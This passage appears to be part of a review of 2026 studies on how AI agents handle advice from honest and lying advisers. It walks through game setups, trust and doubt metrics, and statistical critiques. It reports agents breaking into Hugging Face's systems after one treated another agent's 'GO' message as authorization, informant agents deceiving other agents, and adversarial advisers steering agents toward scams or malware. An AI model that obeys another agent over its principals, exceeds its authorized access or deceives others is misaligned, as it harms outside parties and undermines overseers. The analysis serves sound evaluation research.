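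They replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder set of questions, Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time without advice. When all the advisers' answers were replaced, ordinary consultation lowered its accuracy to 50.6%. With the program, accuracy was 68.6%, mainly because it consulted the advisers on 21% of questions instead of 90%.

Neither comparison checks the program's estimate of T for an individual adviser against that adviser's actual accuracy. The program fits ρ and δ to results, so their values can compensate for estimates of T that are consistently too low. The predicted gain could then be accurate even if the estimate for every good adviser were too low.

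## Lying advisers in games: counting misplaced trust and misplaced doubt

In a game, an adviser can gain by misleading the model, and the model has to decide whether to act on the advice, not just state a belief. An experimenter who controls the adviser knows which advice was honest, and can count how often the model follows a liar and how often it ignores an honest adviser. Some studies report only a score that combines these mistakes with other factors, such as skill at the game.

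Agents already receive advice of this kind outside experiments. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm systems outside the test. But after another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first agent treated the message as authorization and ran the code.

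### Good and bad advice on the same tasks

Robinson and colleagues tested six models as agents on three tasks. In Web Navigation, the agent follows links between pages to find a video game download without landing on a virus. In Online Commerce, it picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a scam. In Code Merging, it picks which of four proposed changes safely fixes a vulnerability. The first two tasks use pages and listings from real websites.

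GPT-5 played the adviser. It had access to the right choice at every step and sent the agent a suggestion. A benevolent adviser argued for the right choice, and a malicious one argued against it. In one task, the malicious adviser praised a 1969 convertible at half the price of the other cars, while the benevolent adviser warned that such a low price called for caution. The agent was told that the suggestions came from an external adviser, but not which kind.

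The researchers define vigilance as the ability to work out which information to use and which to discard, but they measure the share of tasks solved. On average, the agents solved 71% alone, 31% with malicious advice and 91% with benevolent advice. An agent that ignored every suggestion would still have solved 71%, so listening to advice is better than working alone only if more than about two-thirds of advisers are benevolent.

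Solve rates also depend on skill, but a little algebra can roughly separate the two. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent solves alone, b the share of bad suggestions it follows, and g the share of good ones. Suppose that following a malicious suggestion always fails, following a benevolent one always succeeds, and otherwise the agent does as well as it would have done alone. Then

solve rate with malicious advice = s(1 − b)

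solve rate with benevolent advice = s + g(1 − s).

The last two columns of the table solve these equations for b and g.

| Agent | Alone | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser | Bad advice followed | Good advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
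| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | 66% | 62% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | 55% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | 58% | 12% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 57% | 69% |

By this estimate, the agents followed 57% of bad suggestions and 69% of good ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Qwen, Grok and Opus each solved 28% to 30% of tasks when given malicious advice, but Qwen accepted all the good advice and Opus very little of it. The figures for individual models are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks and an agent probably follows advice more often on tasks it finds hard.

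Robinson and colleagues also asked whether agents that do well alone resist malicious advice better. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the correlation between the solve rate alone and the solve rate with malicious advice was 0.28 (p = 0.25). They conclude that ability and vigilance are largely separate, but 18 points can't establish that, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.66. The result also depends heavily on Gemini's performance in Web Navigation, where it solved every task alone and 75% with malicious advice. Without that pair, the correlation is −0.15.

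The solve rate under malicious advice is also a poor measure of vigilance, because the rate rises with skill. An agent that solves 90% of tasks alone and follows half of all bad suggestions has a solve rate of 45%, the same as an agent that solves 60% alone and follows a quarter of bad suggestions.

### A harness that estimates the adviser's intentions

Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice. The researchers infer that the agents can evaluate advice but trust the adviser instead. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a good track record and using it.

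The researchers then built a harness, a program that decides when the agent should follow the adviser. It sends the model three separate queries. In the first, the model extracts the action the adviser recommends. In the second, it rates that action with a value v from −1 to 1, without seeing the adviser's argument. In the third, it states what the agent would do with no advice.

The harness keeps an estimate λ of the probability that the adviser is benevolent, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is benevolent, and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives

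P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)],

but the harness moves λ only part of the way to P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 |v| (P − λ).

If the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the harness follows the adviser when λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

The harness therefore infers intentions entirely from the model's rating of the advice. An honest adviser who recommends something the model wrongly rates as bad will look malicious. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the models' ratings of bad moves were least accurate, the harness did worse than a simple reminder that the advice might be manipulative.

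On the three main tasks, the harness raised the solve rate under malicious advice from 31% to 67%, while the reminder raised it only to 49%. But with benevolent advice, the harness lowered the solve rate from 91% to 74%. The agents solved 71% without an adviser, so the harness kept only about 3 of the 20 percentage points that good advice had added. By the equations above, agents using the harness ignored nearly all advice, following 6% of bad suggestions (down from 57%) and 9% of good ones (down from 69%).

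Robinson and colleagues attribute this loss to the agents' high success rates, which leave less to gain from advice. The update rule also contributes. In Online Commerce and Code Merging the agent makes a single choice, so λ updates only once, to 0.5 + v|v|/4, which always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone will therefore follow the adviser only if v exceeds 0.89, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will never follow it. At v = 0.9, Bayes' rule puts the probability of benevolence at 0.95, but λ reaches only 0.70.

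The researchers' tests with fixed values of τ fit this account. At τ = 0.2, the agents solved every Online Commerce and Code Merging task with a benevolent adviser and none with a malicious one, because the harness always followed the advice. At τ = 0.8, they did about as well as they did alone. At τ = 0.5, where the harness followed any advice the model rated above zero, they solved 55% of Code Merging tasks with malicious advice and 100% with benevolent advice. For Online Commerce, the figures were 58% and 93%.

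With equal numbers of honest and malicious advisers, τ = 0.5 would give average solve rates of 78% and 76% on those two tasks, about ten points better than the agents managed alone. The models' ratings therefore do help separate good advice from bad, but the higher threshold discards most of that information. The lower threshold does not work for every task. In Web Navigation it gave solve rates of 46% with malicious advice and 33% with benevolent advice, perhaps because the models rated even the best links at only 0.05 on average.

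### Claims that are costly to check

The agents in these tasks could judge a suggestion only by thinking about it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can also check some of the sender's claims. The sender knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes of a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. It pays a fee for each attribute it makes a claim about and may stay silent about the rest. Half of the attributes are verifiable, but the receiver pays for each check and can make only a limited number. It then estimates every attribute. The sender benefits when some of those estimates are too high, but it pays a penalty if a check exposes a lie.

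Mahmud and colleagues describe the receiver with four measures. Each attribute has a weight, and the weights sum to one.

- Skepticism is the total weight of the claims that the receiver's estimates contradict.
- Paranoia is the total weight of the *true* claims that the receiver's estimates contradict.
- Pessimism covers the attributes that the sender left out. It is the weighted sum of how far the receiver's estimates fall below the average value for each attribute.
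- Judgment is the weighted accuracy of all the estimates. (The printed formula adds up errors, but the results treat a higher score as better.)

Suppose a car has four attributes of equal weight. The seller claims a sound engine, new tyres and one previous owner, and doesn't mention accidents. Only the engine claim is false. A buyer who believes only the claim about the tyres has a skepticism of 0.50 and a paranoia of 0.25. The difference, 0.25, is the weight of the false claims that the buyer doubted.

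Five models played every combination of sender and receiver, with 90 games per pairing. The table shows the receivers' results with 12 attributes. The values in the column for false claims doubted are skepticism minus paranoia.

| Receiver | Skepticism | Paranoia | False claims doubted | Judgment | Cost of checks | Mean payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
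| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.97 |

The measures of doubt don't predict which model wins. GPT-5 mini was the most paranoid receiver and had the highest payoff. GPT-4.1 mini was the least paranoid, doubted as many false claims as any other model, and had the lowest payoff by a wide margin. In every row, the mean payoff equals judgment minus the cost of checks, to within 0.01. Judgment hardly varied, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how much each model spent on checks. The same holds with 24 attributes.

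An intervention on Grok also suggests this. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a spending limit. Its average payoff rose by 3.6%, mainly because it spent less on checks.

Regret measures how far a receiver fell short of the best play in the tournament. For each game, Mahmud and colleagues subtract the receiver's payoff from the highest payoff that any of the five receivers got in that game. They average this gap for each sender and report the average for the sender against whom the receiver did worst. The benchmark is the best play observed, not a computed optimal policy, and regret partly reflects luck. Suppose two equally good receivers each independently score 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The better of their two scores averages 0.55, so each has an average regret of 0.05 even though neither could have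 learned anything from the other.

Paranoia may have hurt GPT-5 mini's performance so little because the measure treats a slight discount the same as total disbelief. Suppose a sender claims that a numerical attribute is 8, and such claims are true half the time and 2 too high otherwise. An estimate of 7 has the lowest expected squared error, but it always counts as skeptical, and it counts as paranoid whenever the claim is true. A receiver could therefore score high on paranoia because it handles uncertain claims sensibly.

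There is no matching measure for false claims that the receiver believed. Believing them lowers its judgment, but so do paranoia and bad guesses about attributes the sender never mentioned. Some pessimism about unmentioned attributes is also correct, since a seller who says nothing about accidents may be hiding one.

A receiver's scores on the doubt measures also depend on how much the senders lie. Mahmud and colleagues paired a Grok sender with a GPT-5 mini receiver and removed both the checks and the cost of making claims. Grok lied much more, and GPT-5 mini became more paranoid and more pessimistic, and its judgment got worse.

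### Doubt in words and doubt in acts

A listener can also say it doubts a claim and then act on it anyway. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) records what agents say and what they do separately. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point. One agent knows which room is the death room and may tell the others or keep quiet. The others don't know that anyone has this information.

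When an uninformed agent is warned about a room, Casey and colleagues record whether it voices doubt by challenging the warning, asking for justification or reasoning aloud about whether to believe it. They separately record whether it enters the room. Neither score depends on whether the warning was true, so an agent that questions an honest informant gets the same label as one that questions a liar, and a high rate of doubt is neither good nor bad in itself.

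It becomes informative when the analysis covers only honest informants, because all doubt is then misplaced. Across 392 runs of the basic game with eight recent models, the informed agent behaved honestly and warned the others in 79, which gives 237 warned agents. Of those that voiced doubt, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Casey and colleagues' percentages imply roughly these counts:

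| | Entered the death room | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced doubt | 54 | 69 |
| Voiced no doubt | 24 | 90 |

About 52% of the agents seemed to wrongly distrust an honest warning if we count what they said, but only 33% did if we count whether they entered the room. More than half of those who voiced doubt stayed out, and nearly a third of those who entered had voiced none.

The payoffs help explain why an agent that doubts a warning might still obey it. Suppose an agent can either take the marked room alone or share another room with one player, and believes the warning with probability w. Entering the marked room is worth 2 − 3w on average. Sharing is worth 1 if the warning is true. If it is false, the death room is equally likely to be any of the other three, so sharing is worth 1/3 on average. The agent should therefore enter the marked room only if w is below 5/11, or about 45%.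 An agent that gives the warning a 60% chance of being true can reasonably question it and still obey it. As with accuracy, the agent's choice shows only whether its belief was above or below a threshold.

The link between voicing doubt and entering the room is a correlation, and vague warnings might cause both. In a separate experiment, Casey and colleagues compared two methods of making one informed model more honest. Both made it warn the others in nearly every run. With the method that produced longer warnings, 4% of the other agents voiced doubt, compared with 37% with the method that produced short ones.

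Some of the doubt may also have been about whether the informant could know which room was deadly, rather than whether it was honest. In another version of the game, every agent knew that one of them had been told which room was deadly, but not which one. At least one agent entered the death room in 88% of the basic game's runs with an honest informant, but in only 1 of 229 runs of this version. Informants also gave more explicit warnings in this version, which probably explains part of the drop but not all of it, since someone entered the death room 81% of the time in the basic game even when the informant named it outright.

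Four Bridges is much less informative about misplaced trust. Informed agents deceived the others in 73% of the basic runs, but mostly by proposing that someone else take the death room or by staying silent. The skepticism measure doesn't count it when an agent accepts such a proposal and so trusts a liar, because it covers only reactions to warnings, and false warnings were rare.

### One-sided rates and the proportion of liars

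A gullibility rate is the share of malicious suggestions that a model follows. It has the same flaw as a test made up only of false stories, because a model that refuses every suggestion gets a perfect score. Accuracy counts both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt, but when most advisers lie, it can still favour a model that distrusts all of them.

| Listener | Liars rejected | Honest advisers believed | Accuracy if 50% lie | Accuracy if 80% lie |
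|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Trusts everyone | 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Discerning | 75% | 90% | 82.5% | 78% |

When 80% of advisers lie, the discerning listener is less accurate than one that never listens. The average of the first two columns does not depend on the proportion of liars, and it is 82.5% for the discerning listener and 50% for each of the others. The rates in those columns also determine d′ and the criterion.

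However, the average can penalise a listener for correctly allowing for the proportion of liars. Suppose a listener knows that 80% of advisers lie, and one adviser's manner doubles the odds that the adviser is honest. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so the adviser is still probably lying and the listener should reject the advice. A listener that reasons this way will reject many honest advisers and get a low average, even though its decisions are the best possible for that population. Reporting both rates is safest, because readers can then apply the proportion of liars they expect.

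*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt in a simulation of New York City. Blue agents try to reach a destination, while Red agents with hidden identities try to send them past advertising billboards. Gullibility is the share of Red agents' billboard suggestions that a Blue agent follows on its next move. Over-refusal is the share of other Blue agents' helpful suggestions that it does not follow.

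Blue agents rejected more than 90% of Red suggestions in all ten rounds of training, so the gullibility rate had little room to fall. Over-refusal fell in the later rounds, which suggests the agents became more willing to take good advice without becoming much easier to fool. But an agent may decline a helpful suggestion because it has a better route, so not every refusal is misplaced doubt.

Two rates per suggestion can fail to reflect what happens over a whole journey. In the safest round, 70.7% of Blue agents still passed a billboard at some point. An agent that rejects each suggestion with 90% probability has a 72% chance of accepting at least one out of twelve. Repetition probably explains only part of this, because 57% of agents that met only one Red agent also passed a billboard. Some may have done so by chance, and a run without Red agents would show how many.

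### Credulity as scored by a model

Suggestions and moves are easy to count, but trust in free conversation has to be judged. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a language model to judge it. In the study, agents bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer has a highest acceptable price and the seller a lowest one, and the gap between them is the surplus that a deal divides. In the one-sided conditions, one agent knows both limits and the other knows only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 read each conversation and rated the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting, even against its own interest), with 2 as neutral.

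The judge gave the five models average credulity scores of 2.25 to 2.69 when they were the uninformed side, which means it considered them mildly credulous. It gave the informed side honesty scores of only 1.01 to 1.26 out of 4. The uninformed side still took 58% to 70% of the surplus with every model, so the credulity score doesn't measure harm from misplaced trust. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the uninformed side's large share to its ambitious offers, towards which the informed side moved.

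Training produced a similar mismatch. When the researchers trained a buyer to maximise its profit, it gained about 10 to 14 percentage points more of the surplus in games where neither side knew the other's limit, but the judge rated it slightly more credulous in those games, by 0.11. In one example from a related training run, the trained agents wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as the untrained ones, and only their offers changed. A judge that relies mostly on wording could miss such a change.

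The scale also doesn't measure whether the trust was misplaced. A buyer who accepts a true statement without question can get the same 3 as one who accepts a lie. The judge sees both agents' real limits, so it may rate an accepting reply as more credulous when the claim is false, even though the agent could not know that.

Judges' mistakes also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model responds credulously in 20% of conversations and another in 40%, and a judge flags 80% of credulous responses but also 30% of reasonable ones. The judge will report rates of 40% and 50%, a difference half as large as the real one. If the judge's mistakes depend on which model it is judging, the ranking can be wrong too. GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the five models tested, and it gave itself the lowest credulity score in both one-sided conditions. One margin was only 0.03 and the scores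 may be fair, but we can't tell from one judge's scores alone.

Model judges can find it hard to agree on how far an agent gave in to manipulation. Sinha and colleagues had three models rate 200 journeys on this and on how well each agent stuck to its goal. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.65 for sticking to the goal but only 0.20 for manipulation, so they don't base strong claims on the manipulation ratings.

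Casey and colleagues got much better agreement by asking narrower questions. Their three judges came from companies whose models were not among the eight tested. The judges labelled what each message said, such as whether it challenged another player's claim, without knowing which room was deadly or who had been told. A fixed program then combined the labels with the game record to classify doubt. All three judges' labels led to the same classification for 210 of the 237 warned agents. Judges who agree can still share a mistake, and the study's human check covered deception, not doubt.

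In a similar check, a judge model from another company could rate the bargaining transcripts again without seeing the real limits. This would show how much the credulity scores depend on hindsight and on GPT-5.2 judging itself.

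## Relying, checking and refusing when each has a cost

An agent that can pay to check a partner's work can check too much as well as trust too much. Judging how much is too much requires knowing the best possible policy. In the used-car game, Mahmud and colleagues could only compare each receiver with the best play in their own tournament. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a program can calculate the best action exactly. In each one, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help the partner improve or pay for a guaranteed result. The prompt gives the partner's failure rate, the cost of a failure and how the partner may change.

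Of the seven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios, and they often chose protection or tests that were not worth it.

### Calculating the best decision

In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a large job of type X. For each job, the model either delegates, which is free, or buys a backup, which guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. For the three jobs in order, failure costs 4, 8 and 12, and a backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the partner's strength at X, with strong and weak equally likely.

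The calculation starts from the last job and works backwards. If the partner succeeded at the first X job, the probability of being strong at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, and the software change lowers it to 0.725. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job, so delegating it costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup. If the partner failed at the first job, the chance of success on the last one is 51%. Delegating would then cost 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup.

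Delegating the first job gives an expected cost of 6.63 over all three jobs, compared with 7.54 for buying a backup. Of the 0.91 saved, 0.68 comes from the first job itself. The other 0.23 comes from using that job's result to decide whether to delegate the last one.

In symbols, let h be everything the model has seen so far, a an action and o the feedback that might follow. The expected cost of an action, assuming the best decisions afterwards, is

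Q(h, a) = expected cost of a now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over all possible feedback, and V is the expected cost of the best action in the situation that results:

V(h) = the smallest Q(h, a) over all available actions.

After the third decision V is zero, which gives the calculation its starting point.

The regret of an action, Q(h, a) − V(h), is how much more it is expected to cost than the best action. Buying a backup for the first job has a regret of 0.91. Because costs differ between scenarios, Chu and Huang divide each regret by the gap in expected cost between the best and worst actions available at that point. This normalized regret runs from 0 for the best action to 1 for the worst.

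With only two options, every mistake has a normalized regret of 1. Buying a backup for the last job after a success wastes 0.32, and delegating the job after a failure wastes 2.38, yet both score 1. Adding a much worse option can bring a mistake's score close to 0. If the options cost 3, 3.5 and 20, choosing the one that costs 3.5 scores only 0.03, but it would score 1 if the option that costs 20 were removed.

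Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people's reliance on AI advice should be measured by how much worse their errors make the outcome, because an error hardly matters when the options are nearly equal. Plain regret weights errors this way, but the normalization partly removes that weighting.

### When a check is worth nothing

The value of a check is how much it lowers expected later losses, before subtracting its fee. An informative check can have a value of zero.

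Suppose a partner gives the model a calculation that has a 40% chance of being right. The model can use it, which costs 20 if the calculation is wrong, or discard it and pay 3 for a guaranteed answer. The model can also pay 0.5 for a check that gives the correct verdict 80% of the time.

If the calculation passes, the probability that the informant's answer is right rises to 73%. Using that answer would still cost 5.45 on average, because a wrong answer costs 20, so the model should take the guaranteed answer at a cost of 3. If the calculation fails, the probability drops to 14%, and the model should again take the guaranteed answer. The check moves the model's belief by 1.39 in log-odds either way but doesn't change the decision, so running it only raises the total cost from 3 to 3.5.

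The value of the check depends on the cost of an error, even though the partner and the check stay the same.

| Cost of using a wrong answer | Best action after a pass | Best action after a fail | Value of the check before its fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Use the partner's answer | Use the partner's answer | 0 |
| 6 | Use the partner's answer | Buy the guaranteed answer | 0.60 |
| 8 | Use the partner's answer | Buy the guaranteed answer | 0.36 |
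| 20 | Buy the guaranteed answer | Buy the guaranteed answer | 0 |

With a fee of 0.5, the model should check only if an error costs between about 4.5 and 6.8. Below that range it should use the answer without checking, and above it, it should refuse the answer without checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that act on stored information. For example, an agent might reasonably post routine documents to a remembered address without checking it, but confirm the same address before shipping something valuable. If the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking when the risk is so high that even a good result could not justify going ahead.

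In the last row of the table, a perfect check would be worth 1.20 because it would let the model safely use the partner's answer 40% of the time. In the first row, even a perfect check is worth nothing, because using a wrong answer loses less (2) than replacing it (3). *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general rule that observing the true state has no value if one action is best in every state that is still possible.

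A decision to check is therefore an ambiguous sign of distrust. If the penalty for an error is 8, the check can change the decision only when the partner's answer has between a 29% and an 87% chance of being right. A model that trusts the partner more or less than that has no use for the check.

### How the seven models did

| Model | All three decisions correct | Decision accuracy | Normalized regret (%) | Both histories correct |
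|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 99.0% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 93.2% | 3.72 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 90.1% | 1.19 | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 91.0% | 2.96 | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 85.0% | 6.68 | 86.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 80.9% | 7.99 | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 81.0% | 5.19 | 80.6% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with pairs of histories.

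Sol solved these problems almost perfectly, so the prompts didn't make the other models' errors unavoidable. But some of those errors have nothing to do with trust. An answer that the scoring program can't read counts as an error and ends the scenario. DeepSeek lost 82 later decisions this way. Each unreadable answer can eliminate at most two later decisions, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors must have been unreadable answers. This helps explain why DeepSeek had only a third of Gemini's normalized regret despite being less accurate.

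A high score also doesn't always require learning from the partner's results. In 47 of the 324 scenarios, the best fixed plan does as well as any plan that responds to feedback.

### Responding to evidence and still choosing badly

To test directly how a model responds to evidence, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same earlier actions, but they differ in the feedback or in the rules that produced it. The model makes one decision per prompt. The best action changes between the two prompts in 31 pairs and stays the same in the other five. Zhang and colleagues tested similar changes by swapping histories, but in Chu and Huang's pairs each decision also has a correct answer.

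In one of the five stable pairs, the partner succeeds at the first X job and then either succeeds or fails at the Y job. Performance at Y provides no evidence about performance at X, so the model should delegate the last X job in both cases.

Chu and Huang scored each pair of prompts in two ways. Relation agreement requires only that the model change or keep its choice between the two prompts as it should. Paired accuracy requires it to choose the best action in both. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek had perfect relation agreement, but their paired accuracy was 97.2%, 86.1% and 94.4%, respectively.

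A scenario about contracts shows how the scores can differ. The partner has worked under a default contract, and the model sees whether the work passed a quality check. For the remaining jobs, the model can keep the default contract, pay more for a performance contract that may get the partner to work harder, or pay for a guaranteed result. It can also buy an audit. The best choice is the default contract after a pass and the performance contract after a fail. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a pass and the guaranteed result after a fail.

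With some invented costs, the pattern looks like this:

| Contract | Expected cost after a pass | Expected cost after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Performance | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Guaranteed | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A model that chose as Gemini and Sonnet did would correctly become more careful after bad news, but would lose 0.5 more than necessary each time. A listener with a calibration slope of 1 and the wrong intercept makes the same kind of error.

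All six models other than Sol responded in the right direction to the contract evidence but chose wrongly in at least one of the two cases. That pair accounts for six of the 20 such mismatches in the experiment, including Gemini's only one. The differences between models are also uncertain because the experiment had only 36 pairs and one response to each prompt. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's paired accuracy is 71% to 94%.

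A model can also score well on relation agreement without good judgement. The best action changes in 31 of the 36 pairs, so a model that always changed its choice would agree in 86% of them. The best action stays the same in only five pairs, which is too few to show how often a model reacts to irrelevant evidence.

### Unnecessary tests

In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two contributors before work began, and one of the two might later be replaced. Testing was the best decision in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32.

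| Model | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Unnecessary tests with no value even if free | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

The models bought 108 unnecessary tests. In 61 of these cases, the test would have had no value even if it were free, because its result could not lower later costs. All but one of the 108 were tests of the contributor who would not be replaced, which is the more sensible one to test because the result will still apply later. The models seem to have picked the better contributor to test but misjudged whether to test at all.

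Other unnecessary tests had some value, but less than their fee. In a scenario about an archive, a test cost 0.30 and lowered later costs by 0.046, so buying it raised the expected total by only 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262. Six models bought it. Measuring accuracy alone treats this small error the same as a costly failure.

Using only scenarios that call for a test would have hidden how often some models test unnecessarily. Gemini and Sonnet each chose the best test in 38 of those 42 scenarios, more than any model except Sol. But in the 32 scenarios that called for no test, Gemini avoided testing in only 6 and Sonnet in only 3. The total number of tests can also be misleading. DeepSeek bought between 41 and 45 tests, close to the ideal 42, but at least five were unnecessary.

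A model can also learn about a partner from the results of ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the first action with the lowest immediate cost would hide information worth more than the action saved. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's shipping route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. Reserving both would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, so its expected total cost was 8.681, compared with 9.282 for reserving both. Sonnet chose the action with the lowest immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku chose it in all 15.

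Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the model could pay for an audit to get the feedback. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but never chose the informative action in the ordinary versions, where the feedback came with the work itself. Its willingness to pay for tests, including ones it didn't need, is therefore a poor measure of how well it seeks information.

### Supplying the exact probabilities

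A model might choose badly because it misjudges the partner's reliability, or because it can't turn a correct judgement into a good decision. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and added the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states to the prompt. The prompt still omitted the cost of each action.

The probabilities helped only a little. Across the seven models, 396 decisions had the same history and a readable answer in both runs. Of these, 18 improved and 10 got worse. Haiku corrected six mistakes and made five new ones. The number of scenarios Qwen solved completely rose from 12 to 20, but only two of its decisions improved in the comparison of readable answers, so most of its gain may have come from giving answers that the program could read.

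Chu and Huang conclude that explicit probabilities fix some errors while causing others. The claim that probabilities cause errors is doubtful, because Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per condition. Language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some decisions would have changed even without the probabilities. They could have found out how many by running the original prompts twice.

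In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), by contrast, supplying probabilities made a large difference. In one task, a prize is in one of three boxes, and the model can open boxes to check them or commit to a guess. Each check reduces the eventual reward. When the prompt gave the probability for each box, Qwen3-8B's average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the reference policy's 0.649. The probabilities probably helped more here because Qwen could not work them out for itself, whereas Chu and Huang's models could calculate them from the stated rules. With Qwen's reasoning turned off, supplying the probabilities left its average reward almost unchanged.

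### What a bad decision does not reveal

Even with exact costs, an error doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a model buys a backup for the last X job after the partner succeeded at the first. Delegating is better if the partner's chance of success is above 70.8%, and the correct estimate is 73.5%. The model may have underestimated the partner by about three percentage points. Or it may have judged the partner correctly but treated a failure as costing more than 13.2 instead of 12. The prompt tells the model to minimize expected cost, so the choice is an error in either case, but only the first explanation involves too little trust.

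Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to separate a model's belief from the probability at which it would act. They asked models 16 questions about each of many cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and estimated both from the answers. Some questions described the same decision in different terms. For example, a rule to act above a probability of one third is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one. When the question described a bet, weaker models often needed a stronger belief before they would act. Someone who saw only their refusals to bet could mistake caution about losses for doubt about the facts. The strongest model showed little of this effect.

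A model may also fail to use a belief it can report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a grid chose a direction it correctly reported as blocked. Similarly, a model that buys a pointless test could still have an accurate estimate of its partner's reliability.

Chu and Huang's overall scores also include planning skills that have little to do with trust. In an assembly task, the model could pay to improve either the timing of the work or the compatibility of the parts. Improving compatibility would raise its success rate by 22.5 percentage points, compared with 15.75 for timing, but timing mattered more for the later jobs. Sonnet chose compatibility, which had an expected cost of 14.31, compared with 12.39 for timing. It overlooked the effect of timing on the later jobs, which is a planning error rather than a misjudgment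 of its partner.

The partners mostly make mistakes rather than deceive. They fail at rates fixed by the rules, so these scores do not predict how a model would treat an adviser who lies when it is advantageous. The prompts also state those rules in full, but outside the benchmark a model would have to estimate a partner's initial reliability, the chance that it had changed and how harmful a mistake would be. Errors in those estimates could matter more than errors in the calculation.

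### Measuring trust by paid checks

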